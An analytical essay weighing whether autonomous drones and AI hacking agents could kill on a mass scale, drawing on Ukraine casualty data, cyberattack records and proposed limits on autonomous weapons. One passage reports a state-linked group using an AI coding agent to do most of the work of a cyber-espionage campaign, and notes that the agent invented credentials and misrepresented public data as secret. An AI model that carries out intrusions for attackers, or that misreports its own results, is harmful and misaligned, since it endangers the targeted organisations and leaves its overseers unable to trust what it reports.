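Cost exchange compares what an attacker spends on a weapon with what the defender spends to stop it. A Shahed-type drone costs about $35,000. The Week reports that the Patriot and THAAD missiles American forces fired in the Gulf cost $4 million to $12 million each, 114 to 343 times as much. "That cost curve is in the wrong direction," Michael Horowitz told the magazine. If Ukraine had fired one $4 million missile at each of the roughly 5,000 drones Russia was launching every month in late 2025, it would have spent $20 billion a month. It could not have bought that many missiles anyway, because American factories delivered only about 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025.

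Interceptor drones can shift the cost advantage to the defender. Ukrainian models generally cost a few thousand dollars. If one costs $3,000 and it takes three to bring down a Shahed, the defender spends $9,000 to stop a $35,000 weapon.

The defender's cost advantage disappears again when the attacker's drone is cheap. A basic Molniya cost about $1,500 in May 2026, according to Beskrestnov's figures, cited by Libertad Digital. Three interceptors would cost six times as much. Russell's argument concerns weapons that cost this much or less, so a cheap defense against Shaheds does not settle whether he is right. Guns, nets and lasers might still be cheap enough, and Ukraine's 91 percent suggests that some defense is.

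These sums leave out radars, crews and whatever the drone would have destroyed. A government may sensibly spend $4 million to save a power station or an apartment building. An attacker, for its part, pays for all the drones that fail:

cost per arrival = price of a drone ÷ share that arrive

When Ukraine stopped 98 percent of Shaheds, each one that got through cost Russia about $1.75 million. In late November 2026, when Ukraine stopped 83 percent, each cost about $206,000. A $1,000 drone with a one-in-four chance of getting through costs only $4,000 per arrival, so intercepting small drones matters much more to the argument about mass killing.

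### Deaths per arrival in cities

United Nations monitors verified that long-range weapons killed 682 civilians in Ukraine in 2025 and injured 4,443, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Welsch counts about 56,700 drones and missiles launched that year, of which 8,424 got through. That is one civilian death for every 12 that got through, or for every 83 launched.

Russia launched more long-range drones in 2025 than the 39,000 in Kallenborn's calculation. Those drones and about 2,000 missiles killed 682 civilians. In some months more than a third of the drones were decoys, but the gap between the calculated and actual deaths is far too large for decoys to explain.

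The drones alone killed fewer than one person per 12 arrivals. Missiles carry bigger warheads and get through more often. Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026) describes the attack of 2 June 2026, in which Russia launched 656 drones and 73 missiles. Thirty-three of each struck, or 5 percent of the drones and 45 percent of the missiles. At least 22 people died, or one for every three arrivals, although many residents had taken shelter. From 1 to 3 December 2026, at least 33 people died in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia during heavy drone attacks, but Interfax-Ukraine attributes 11 of those deaths to a missile and a glide bomb.

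These rates may not apply to Russell's weapons. Russia has aimed many of its long-range drones at power stations, railways and factories. Ukrainian cities have sirens, shelters and years of practice. The Shahed is also a poor weapon for killing individuals. Welsch estimates that the drones and missiles that got through in December 2025 carried about 61 metric tons of explosives. Long-range weapons killed 34 civilians that month, according to the United Nations' *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, or one for every 1.8 tons. Most of the explosive energy went into buildings and equipment. The proponents argue that small drones would waste far less of it.

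A few weapons of any kind can kill many people when they hit a defenseless crowd without warning, which makes deaths per arrival high. The 2023 attack on the academy in Homs killed at least 89. In December 2025, drone strikes on a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi, Sudan, killed more than 100 people, according to the World Health Organization. On 2 November 2026, ordinary Russian bombs killed 72 people in the Ukrainian town of Komyshuvakha, where civilians had gathered to receive aid, according to Blick's *Diese Uno-Bilanz zu getöteten Zivilisten ist schockierend* (2026).

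### Civilians within range of small drones

Small piloted drones are closer to the weapons Russell describes, and the number of civilians they kill has risen quickly. The UN's figures below include only deaths and injuries that its monitors could verify.

| Period | Killed by short-range drones | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |
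| September 2026 | 87 | 475 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

The 2025 total was 120 percent higher than the year before, according to Ukrinform. Deaths in the first half of 2026 were almost twice those in the same months of 2025 (Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026)), and Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reports that July was the worst month of the war. For August, UNN's *How many civilians in Ukraine were killed due to Russia’s aggression* (2026) gives only a combined share for killed and injured, 30 percent of 2,721, or about 816 people. Without August, deaths in 2026 had reached 684 by the end of October, with the September figures taken from UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026).

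Small drones have also made many areas near the front "effectively uninhabitable", according to Danielle Bell, who heads the UN monitoring mission. Residents who had left told her staff that they felt hunted while shopping, cycling or walking their dogs (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026)). Choussat expects something similar after a large attack on a city, with survivors unable to go out for food or medical care. A weapon could empty a town this way while killing only a small part of its population.

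The closest thing to a test is Kherson, a city under constant attack across a river from Russian forces. Tens of thousands of people still live there within reach of small drones. In July 2026 all weapons together killed 34 people in the city and injured 424. By October the toll for the whole Kherson region had fallen to 6 killed and 105 injured, perhaps partly because of a local ceasefire, according to the Bulgarian article *Кървав октомври 2026 г* (2026). But Russian pilots had to fly the drones, and the city has nets, jammers and frightened, careful residents.

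### Drones per casualty

Drones cause most of the casualties on the front, though nobody outside the two armies can measure the share exactly. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, attributed more than 90 percent of Russian losses to drones (Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*). The government's figure for 2025, more than 80 percent, was a share of targets destroyed, including vehicles and other drones.

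A rough check shows how many drones this takes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Army of Drones bonus program delivers results* counts 819,737 hits confirmed by video in 2025, nearly 240,000 of which killed or critically wounded a Russian soldier. Ukrainian companies were making about 4.5 million small attack drones a year by then. Dividing one by the other gives:

4,500,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 19 drones per soldier killed or critically wounded

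Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch that specializes in drones, reported hitting 8,473 soldiers in November 2025 and killing 4,868 of them, or 57 percent (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine says drones hit 23,441 Russian targets in November*). If the same share of soldiers hit by drones died over the whole year, drones killed about 138,000 soldiers, or one for every 33 drones made.

Both numbers in the division are uncertain. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* describes the 4.5 million as a target, which factories may have missed. The army used some of the drones it received that year for training and kept others in storage, and a smaller number launched would mean fewer drones per casualty. Hits on vehicles must also have killed soldiers who are not counted in the 240,000.

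Other errors push the ratio up. Ukrainian units earn points for each confirmed hit and can exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. Two units may film and claim the same wounded man. Many hits came from larger reusable bombers, which the 4.5 million may not include.

An independent casualty estimate gives a similar result. Britain's defence ministry estimated that Russia had about 415,000 killed and wounded in 2025. If drones caused 80 percent of those casualties, that is 332,000 people, or one for every 14 drones. This count includes lighter wounds, so it should give fewer drones per casualty than a count that leaves them out.

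The ratio for 2026 looks about the same or slightly worse. Fedorov said that drones had killed or seriously wounded around 167,000 Russian soldiers by late June, according to *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones*. At 7 to 10 million drones a year, Ukraine would have made 3.3 to 4.7 million by then, or 20 to 28 for each of those casualties. More of the drones had final guidance than a year before, so one might have expected the ratio to improve. Perhaps Russian soldiers had become harder to find, or output grew faster than the army could use it.

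Most drones are sent at targets other than people. Dividing the 4.5 million drones by the 819,737 confirmed hits of any kind gives 5.5 drones per hit, an 18 percent success rate, consistent with the 10 to 20 percent that CSIS found for pilots without final guidance. A force that attacked only people would need fewer than 19 drones per casualty, as long as people remained in the open.

### Attrition or mass killing

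These ratios show what a million drones might do if each record held at that scale. The long-range row includes missiles, so it overstates how deadly drones are.

| Record or assumption | Drones per death | Deaths from one million drones |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range attacks on Ukraine, 2025 | 83 | 12,000 |
| Small drones against Russian soldiers, 2025 | 33 | 30,000 |
| Kallenborn's comparison with a million drones | 25 | 40,000 |
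| Kallenborn's calculation with 39,000 drones | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Nothing that has happened in Ukraine supports an estimate of one death per drone. Kallenborn's looser comparison, which equates a million drones with one early atomic bomb, is surprisingly close to the front-line record. By Ukraine's own figures, its drones killed about as many people in 2025 as the Hiroshima bomb had killed by the end of 1945.

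Skeptics can accept that and still reject the label "weapon of mass destruction." The killing took a year and a large corps of pilots, and it amounted to a few hundred soldiers a day along a front of more than a thousand kilometers. Artillery has done the same in earlier wars, and it isn't called a weapon of mass destruction. Millions of drones have been used, but no single drone attack has killed a thousand people. RUSI adds that Ukraine was still taking heavy casualties and slowly losing ground despite being among the world's best at using drones. The point about ground is weaker now, because in the spring of 2026 Russia suffered its first net loss of territory since 2023, but the front has still not collapsed.

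Proponents answer that soldiers are about the hardest people to kill with a drone. They live in small groups underground, wear armor, carry jammers and watch the sky. Most cities have no such protection. Choussat thinks a government can protect a military base or a parliament but not every street, and that the defenses have to be in place before the attack, which gives the attacker time to study them.

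The war in Ukraine supports both sides of the argument. Kyiv has stopped more than nine in ten drones for months at a time, using an air force, a nationwide warning system and an industry that redesigns its interceptors every few weeks. A city at peace has almost none of these. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 caught the defenders unprepared. Ukrainian sources claim that its 117 drones hit about 41 aircraft, roughly one for every three drones, but outside estimates are lower. Each drone had a human pilot, and the targets were parked aircraft, whereas people run and hide.

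I would give surprise more weight than the skeptics do, but give less weight to the idea that a city would stay helpless. Deaths per drone would probably be highest in the first minutes and fall steeply once people were indoors. The size of the first wave, which is limited by how many drones an attacker can have in the air at once, would therefore matter more than the total stock.

### Measurements that would decide

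Ukraine's air force could publish the share of drones it stops for each size of attack, counting decoys separately and reporting towns near the front separately from Kyiv. If the share that gets through stays level as attacks grow from hundreds of drones to thousands, step 4 is wrong for defended cities. A sudden jump in that share at some attack size would support Russell.

UN monitors report deaths from missiles and long-range drones together, so the data give only an upper limit on deaths per arriving drone. Separate counts would give the actual figure. For short-range drones, the number of deaths is known and the missing figure is the number launched. An estimate of how many drones Russia sends against Kherson in a month would show how many it takes to kill one civilian who is careful but has to go out.

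Nobody can measure what would happen in an unprepared city, but governments could get better evidence than they have. They could fly harmless drones over a mock town defended only by ordinary police, and record how many reached a volunteer and how long people took to get indoors. To kill 100,000 people with a million drones, an attacker would need one death for every ten drones, more than three times the rate Ukrainian pilots achieved against soldiers in 2025. If autonomous drones in the trial reached fewer than one volunteer for every ten launched, a million of them would not kill 100,000 people.

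## Could copies of software cause mass deaths with no weapon at all?

The damage drones can do depends on how many factories build and how many get past defenses. An AI agent that breaks into computer systems needs no factory. Anyone with one working agent can run as many copies as the available computing power allows, and each copy can reach a target on another continent in seconds. It is harder to explain how these attacks would kill people.

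### From the forecast to a real campaign

Brundage and colleagues expected in 2018 that AI would make fraudulent messages cheaper and take over much of the skilled labor of hacking, with programs that broke into computers by themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying campaign discovered in mid-September 2025. The company blamed a group working for the Chinese state, which had misused its programming agent, Claude Code. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, notes that only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

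If people still had to do 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same team could attempt five to ten times as many break-ins, but no more. Anthropic said that people made only a handful of decisions in each operation, but that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that the company had published too little evidence for anyone to verify its account.

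The copies also ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, and the company closed the accounts once it understood what was happening. It could not do this to an attacker who runs an open model on private machines. Open models have so far been weaker, but the best are only months behind the best closed ones.

### Flaws found and flaws used

Hackers often get in through flaws in software, and AI has become very good at finding these. Security organizations had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The count comes from the American security company VulnCheck, and Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Some of it is bookkeeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) points out that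 VulnCheck and the software platform GitHub had both expanded their cataloging and added old records. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of flaws.)

Attackers use only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and that share has changed little. The rate is similar for flaws found with AI, of which attackers had used 14 out of 1,061, or 1.3 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* reports that Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, concluded from these figures in July that, for now, the strongest models probably help defenders more than attackers.

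The number of usable flaws has since grown, because their share has held steady while the total number of flaws has risen fast. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws, or about 83 a month, to its list of those that attackers had used. By mid-November the year's additions had reached 1,363, or about 190 a month since the end of June. Some of this may reflect better detection. But Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's separate and much narrower count also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known use also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

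### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites run on the programming language PHP. Researchers at the security company Calif, working with an AI model, found two critical flaws in it in August, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). The details leaked two days before the planned announcement, and the PHP developers rushed out a fix on 21 October. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised anyone who could not install the fix to go offline. London's Metropolitan Police and several Dutch government services took down their websites, as did Australia's cybersecurity agency, whose site carried guidance on the problem.

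This was close to ideal for a mass attack, because a pair of flaws affected millions of machines and attackers knew about them before most owners could act. Yet by 30 October, website owners had largely escaped a wave of mass hacking, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). About three weeks after the fix, ITPro found reports of millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. In the most serious known case, Chinese hackers got into 25 servers, some reportedly belonging to organizations linked to the US government (TechRadar, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*, 2026).

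Experts told ITPro that the attack was much harder to carry out against a working website than in a demonstration. Servers differ, and an attack that does not suit a server will fail there no matter how many times a program repeats it. The millions of attempts were therefore far less effective than they might appear. A more capable agent might adapt the attack to each server, the kind of skilled work Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make cheap. Some break-ins may also remain undiscovered.

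### Why code rarely kills

As far as is known, nobody died in any of these episodes. This fits the argument that the political scientist Thomas Rid made in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012). Rid defined an act of war as force that is potentially lethal, serves as a means to an end, and has a political purpose. He argued that no cyberattack had ever met this definition and that none was likely to.

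Rid's *More Attacks Less Violence* (2013) explains that code does not "come with its own explosive charge", so it can destroy something only by using energy that the target already contains or produces. Unlike a drone, which carries its own explosive, a program has to find a turbine, a chemical tank or a moving vehicle and use it to cause harm. In September 2024 Israel killed about 40 people by detonating the pagers and radios of Hezbollah members, but it could do so only because its agents had hidden explosives in the devices beforehand.

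Stone, in *Cyber War Will Take Place*, replied that an act of war need not be lethal, since armies also use force to destroy property. He may be right about the word "war", but his point does not support the claim that software could kill on a mass scale. Jason Healey, another expert on cyber conflict, offered a more relevant objection. He agreed in 2013 that nobody had yet died, but expected the danger to grow as people connected more physical machines to networks, from power generators to cars (Breaking Defense's *Cyberwar is over hyped* (2013)). If code depends on its target for destructive energy, connecting more machines increases the damage it could do.

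### Ransomware in hospitals

The best evidence of deaths comes from hospitals, where patients depend on computers that criminals have a motive to attack. Ransomware is software that locks an organization's files until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They matched these attacks with payment records from Medicare, the government insurance program mainly for people over 65.

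The researchers compared the death rate of patients who were already in a hospital on the day its staff discovered an attack with that of patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks. Patients in a hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently left, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked, and subtracted the difference.

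The attacks raised the death rate by 0.77 percentage points, from roughly 37 deaths per thousand patients to 45, an increase of about a fifth. The evidence for this is weak, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time. When the researchers compared these hospitals with ones that criminals attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36 percent. In the 31 most disruptive attacks it was 36 to 55 percent, depending on the comparison. The abstract of the final version, which Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reproduces, gives 34 to 38 percent for all the attacks.

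Deaths within 30 days of leaving the hospital did not rise similarly, so some of the victims may have been people who would have died within weeks anyway. "Dying in a hospital is still a really unlikely event," Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023).

ThreatDown's *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly* estimates that ransomware attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over six years, less than one per attack. Individual cases are hard to prove. An Alabama family sued a hospital over the death of a baby born there during a 2019 attack, and SecureWorld (2024) reports that the hospital settled but denied responsibility. In 2025 a London hospital trust acknowledged that an attack on its blood-testing company had contributed to one patient's death.

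Software copies could let criminals attack far more hospitals at once. The 163 hospitals were about 4 percent of the American total, so the same toll per hospital nationwide would be roughly 1,000 to 1,700 deaths. The real number would probably be higher, because the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance and comes from attacks in which neighboring hospitals took in most of the diverted patients with no rise in their own death rates. If every hospital lost its computers in the same week, there would be no neighbors to help. Even several times 1,700 deaths would be a national disaster but a small fraction of the toll at Hiroshima, and nobody has come close to such an attack.

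### Power, heating and water

Hackers have also reached systems that control physical equipment. These are among the best-documented cases.

| Attack | Effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | about 225,000 customers lost power | crews restored it by hand within six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | part of the city lost power | power returned in about an hour |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | hackers tampered with a safety system | the plant shut itself down |
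| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, November 2023 | a water company lost a pressure controller | staff ran the equipment by hand |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating | heating returned in about two days |

None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone. The Saudi case is the most worrying because the hackers reached equipment meant to prevent explosions and gas leaks. One famous water case may not have been an attack. In 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that a hacker had raised the level of a caustic chemical in the water supply to more than a hundred times normal, and that an operator had immediately reversed the change. The former city manager later said that an employee had probably made a mistake.

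A blackout would have to be long and widespread to kill many people. When a winter storm hit Texas in February 2021, more than four million homes lost power, some for days in freezing weather, and officials counted 246 deaths. Russia, which has some of the world's most experienced hackers, has done far more damage to Ukraine's power supply with missiles and drones than with cyberattacks.

But armies can gain a lot from cyberattacks that kill nobody. On the morning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled satellite modems that Ukrainian forces relied on. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese hackers had hidden in US power, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a war. Keeping such access takes patient, skilled work, so AI agents that can do it would let a state hide in many more networks than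 it can now.

### Where copying stops helping

The number of deaths from such attacks depends on several things besides the number of break-ins:

deaths = systems entered × share that control something dangerous × chance that staff and safety equipment fail to stop it × deaths per accident

Copies of software can look for flaws in parallel without coordinating, but they may still kill very few people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents entered 100,000 systems, one in a thousand of these controlled something dangerous, and one in a hundred attacks on the dangerous ones got past the staff and safety equipment. The result would be one accident. More copies would enter more systems, but that alone would not disable a mechanical safety valve or stop an operator who sees that something is wrong from switching to manual control. Each plant is also different, so what an attacker learns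 at one may be useless at the next.

The weak point of this argument is that studying a particular plant is skilled mental labor, and a sufficiently capable AI could do it for thousands of plants at once. Many sites also use the same equipment. Clubic reports that saboteurs attacked the refrigeration systems of about 700 French supermarkets, and that investigators found controllers of a single brand among the affected equipment. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Spoiled food is far less serious than mass death, but the attack shows that hackers can cause physical damage at hundreds of sites.

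Cars are a more dangerous example, because a moving car already has the energy to kill and nobody outside it can intervene. In 2015 Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep remotely. Brundage and colleagues mentioned the possibility of hackers causing self-driving cars to crash. A large force of autonomous drones would be more dangerous still. Rid says code lacks explosives, but an enemy who took over the drones' software could use explosives that their owner had already supplied and moved into position.

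Simultaneous attacks would also slow repairs. In 2015, Ukrainian crews could drive to the affected substations because there were only a few dozen. With thousands of failures, there would be too few crews and spare parts, and outages that now last hours could last weeks. Such long outages are the most plausible way for a cyberattack to kill large numbers of people, through cold, spoiled medicine and a lack of clean water. Unlike a bomb, they would leave people time to help one another.

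### Defenders have copies too

Software companies can use the same agents to find flaws before attackers do, and they have the advantage of knowing their own code. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's models to find and fix 271 bugs for one release of its Firefox browser. A fix is also software, so a company can send it to every user.

Somebody still has to check each report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and install it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's strongest models to find software flaws, had reported more than 23,000 findings by July, but only 126 had become public catalog entries. In Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026), Ryan Dewhurst, who runs the security company KEVIntel, calls it practically impossible for an organization to fix everything, partly because many do not know what machines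 they own. The US government now gives its agencies three days to fix the most urgent flaws, which Dewhurst considers ambitious.

According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), the PHP developers had known about related problems since 2024 but did not think attackers could use them, and the foundation that maintains the language has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. At the time of the announcement, 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received official fixes. Every published fix also helps attackers work out what the flaw was, and AI makes that faster.

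Security flaws are probably harder to fix in industrial equipment than in websites. Owners keep the equipment for many years and may have to stop production to update it, and manufacturers eventually stop supporting it. The maker of the refrigeration controllers found in France has issued no fixes for them since March. Flaws are therefore likely to go unfixed longest after discovery in the systems that could physically hurt people, so the good record of browser makers is weak evidence about the safety of a chemical plant.

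### Expertise for other weapons

A separate claim is that AI could cause mass deaths by giving more people the expertise to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Copies of the software would supply expert advice rather than carry out attacks, and someone would still have to obtain materials and do the physical work. In *Revolution or Evolution?* (January 2026), Bajema and Zarka concluded that AI had not yet revolutionized the spread of such weapons, because barriers remain and being able to make a weapon is different from wanting to use one. They expected the danger to change over the next ten years, and AI has improved considerably since they wrote. The danger is greatest with biological weapons, because a contagious pathogen, unlike a drone, multiplies by itself.

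## Who would build such a force, and what could stop them

The last step of Russell's argument is that somebody will want to use autonomous weapons against people on a mass scale. Some groups and governments do want to kill large numbers of civilians. It is less clear that any of them would need autonomous weapons to do it, or could get enough of them.

### Armed groups

During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016, the Islamic State group attached explosives to small commercial quadcopters. At one point 12 were overhead at once, according to the general who then led US Special Operations Command. In 2019 an attack on two Saudi oil sites stopped more than half of the country's oil output. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, but later evidence pointed to Iran. Since late 2023 the Houthis have attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones. The attacks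 have killed a small number of sailors but diverted much of the world's shipping around Africa. Mexican drug cartels drop bombs from commercial drones on rivals, soldiers and villages. Mexico's defense ministry counted five such attacks in 2020 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023, though few killed more than one or two people.

These groups have used drones often, but seldom many at a time. *Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) explains why. Terrorists can easily buy 50 drones online, but they also need people to fly them. One study found that a pilot's chance of completing a mission falls sharply with more than about four drones in the air. Fifty drones would therefore need about 13 pilots, and most terrorist cells have only a handful of members. A large group could train that many but would struggle to coordinate them. Software could let the drones coordinate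 themselves, but most terrorists lack the skills this takes.

Affordable drones also carry only a few pounds, so a terrorist may do better with older methods. The truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people and had two main plotters. Drones have advantages for assassination, because many defenses can deal with only one or two at a time and only one needs to get through. Facial recognition software might also allow what Kallenborn and colleagues call "mass discriminatory terrorism", the killing of many chosen people with few other victims.

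The shortage of pilots is less of an obstacle now than it was in 2022. Ukrainian units have flown up to eight drones with a crew of three, and the software that makes this possible will spread. Russell, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, sees no practical way to stop such code from spreading once somebody has adapted it for killing, and no obvious way to prevent attacks with a few homemade autonomous weapons. He thought such attacks might raise the deaths in an atrocity from tens to hundreds.

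Piloted drones killed more than 100 people in Kalogi, Sudan, in December 2025, and Sudan's government blamed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures cited in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), though both the army and the RSF fly them. The US government concluded in January 2025 that members of the RSF had committed genocide. A group with drones and a record of trying to destroy a population therefore already exists, which strongly supports step 5.

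But the RSF also has tens of thousands of fighters. When it captured El Fasher in October 2025, gunmen did most of the killing. Autonomous weapons would make the largest difference to a small cell, which has few people and usually no state to supply it. Groups with a state sponsor, like the RSF or the Houthis, generally have plenty of people. The danger Russell describes would arise if a small group could buy the weapons that only governments can now order in bulk.

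Russell thinks arms sales have already gone some way in that direction. He cites the Kargu, a Turkish drone that its maker advertised as able to attack autonomously. According to the United Nations, the drone reached non-state forces in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. The UN's experts did not establish that any Kargu had chosen its own target, and the company later said an operator always chooses the target. The forces that used it were fighting for Libya's internationally recognized government. The case shows that embargoes on such weapons can fail, but not that terrorists can buy them.

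### Weaker states that want a deterrent

A state that cannot build nuclear weapons might want a drone swarm to frighten off a stronger enemy. A government can deter an attack either by convincing the enemy that an invasion would fail or by threatening terrible retaliation.

Cheap drones are effective against an invasion. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats that sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. He thinks cheap drones and easily copied software will help weaker states more than stronger ones. But deterring an invasion this way requires weapons that hit ships and soldiers, so it gives a government no reason to build weapons for killing civilians.

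The threat of punishment does call for such weapons, but Kallenborn doubted in 2020 that swarms were reliable enough to be a good deterrent, and his doubt is persuasive. Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when the leader orders it and never works otherwise. A swarm might fail on both counts, since the enemy could jam it or shoot it down, and faulty software could make it attack without an order. Enemies must also believe the threat. They can count missiles, but Scharre points out that nobody can judge how good another country's swarming software is without fighting that country. The drones would also need regular updates to stay ahead of new defenses.

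Iran's experience supports the doubt. Its large stock of attack drones and missiles did not stop Israel and the United States from bombing it in June 2025. The test is incomplete because most Iranian drones fly to fixed coordinates and Israel could expect to shoot down nearly all of them. Iran did more damage in the Gulf states in 2026, so a swarm might frighten a poorly defended neighbor even if it could not deter a major power. A ruler could also use one against people at home, where it would face no foreign air defenses.

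### Major powers and discriminating weapons

The United States, Russia and China can already destroy cities with nuclear weapons and gain little from another way to do it. They want drones that defeat armies. In a battle, a drone that attacks the right things is worth much more than one that attacks anything it finds:

cost per military target attacked = price of a drone ÷ share of drones that choose a military target

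An army would gain from paying for better targeting software even if it cared nothing for civilians. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a crude drone costs $1,000 and chooses a military target one time in ten, because most of what it sees is civilian, friendly or already destroyed. The army then spends $10,000 on drones for each military target it attacks. If better software raised the price of a drone to $1,500 but made it choose correctly nine times in ten, the army would spend about $1,700 per target.

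Scharre adds that armies have less need for autonomy against people than against equipment. Drones sent to destroy an enemy's radars may have to choose their own targets if heavy jamming cuts their links to operators. People move slowly enough that an operator can usually keep up. Scharre concedes that the trenches in Ukraine are an exception, because jamming is heavy there and many of the targets are individual soldiers.

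None of this would prevent someone from misusing the finished weapon. The major powers would probably contribute to mass killing mainly through factories that make autonomous weapons cheap and sales that spread them.

The United States is now organizing to buy such weapons in bulk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, according to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He wants a "high-low mix" of a few sophisticated weapons and large numbers of cheap autonomous ones. A preparatory team, Project Agincourt, has a year to set up the command.

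The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a one-page memo they sent to senior Pentagon officials on 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They set a deadline of 31 December for talks with Congress about letting the command buy its own equipment, as the armed services do, and plan to give President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. They describe the command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange".

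Congress may not cooperate. The president can create the command under existing law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, but Vincent reports that it needs new legislation. The Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special purchasing powers may need a new law. Only the Senate's version of the annual defense bill provides for a similar command, and the title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that even that provision may not survive. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can hand over powers he already has.

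Nothing in the published plans suggests weapons meant for use against civilians. But the command would be a permanent customer for cheap autonomous weapons, and Russell expects terrorists to eventually obtain weapons that armies ordered.

A military that wants discriminating weapons may still field them before they discriminate well. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some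 were at an early stage. But the office that teaches these principles had only three of its ten positions filled in February, and the Pentagon is unlikely to add staff.

### Four kinds of limit

Governments, researchers and campaigners have discussed many limits on autonomous weapons. Four of them would interfere with different parts of Russell's argument.

| Limit | What it would interfere with | Who would have to comply |
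|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | mass production of weapons suited to killing crowds (step 3) | governments and arms makers |
| Minimum size, or a cap on numbers | cheap storage and transport (step 3) | governments and arms makers |
| Checks on bulk buyers | supply to people who want to kill civilians (steps 3 and 5) | makers of civilian drones and parts |
| Human judgment over attacks | launching many weapons with few people (steps 1 and 2) | armed forces |

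None of them affects step 4, the claim that defenses will fail. Governments can work on defenses without anyone else's agreement, and Kallenborn and colleagues recommend protecting airports, critical infrastructure and heads of state first.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can predict, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Scharre also thinks a ban on targeting people is worth exploring. Soldiers can escape a machine that hunts tanks by leaving their tank, but they have no similar way to escape one that hunts people. Armies also have less need for weapons that target people, and the public finds them especially repellent.

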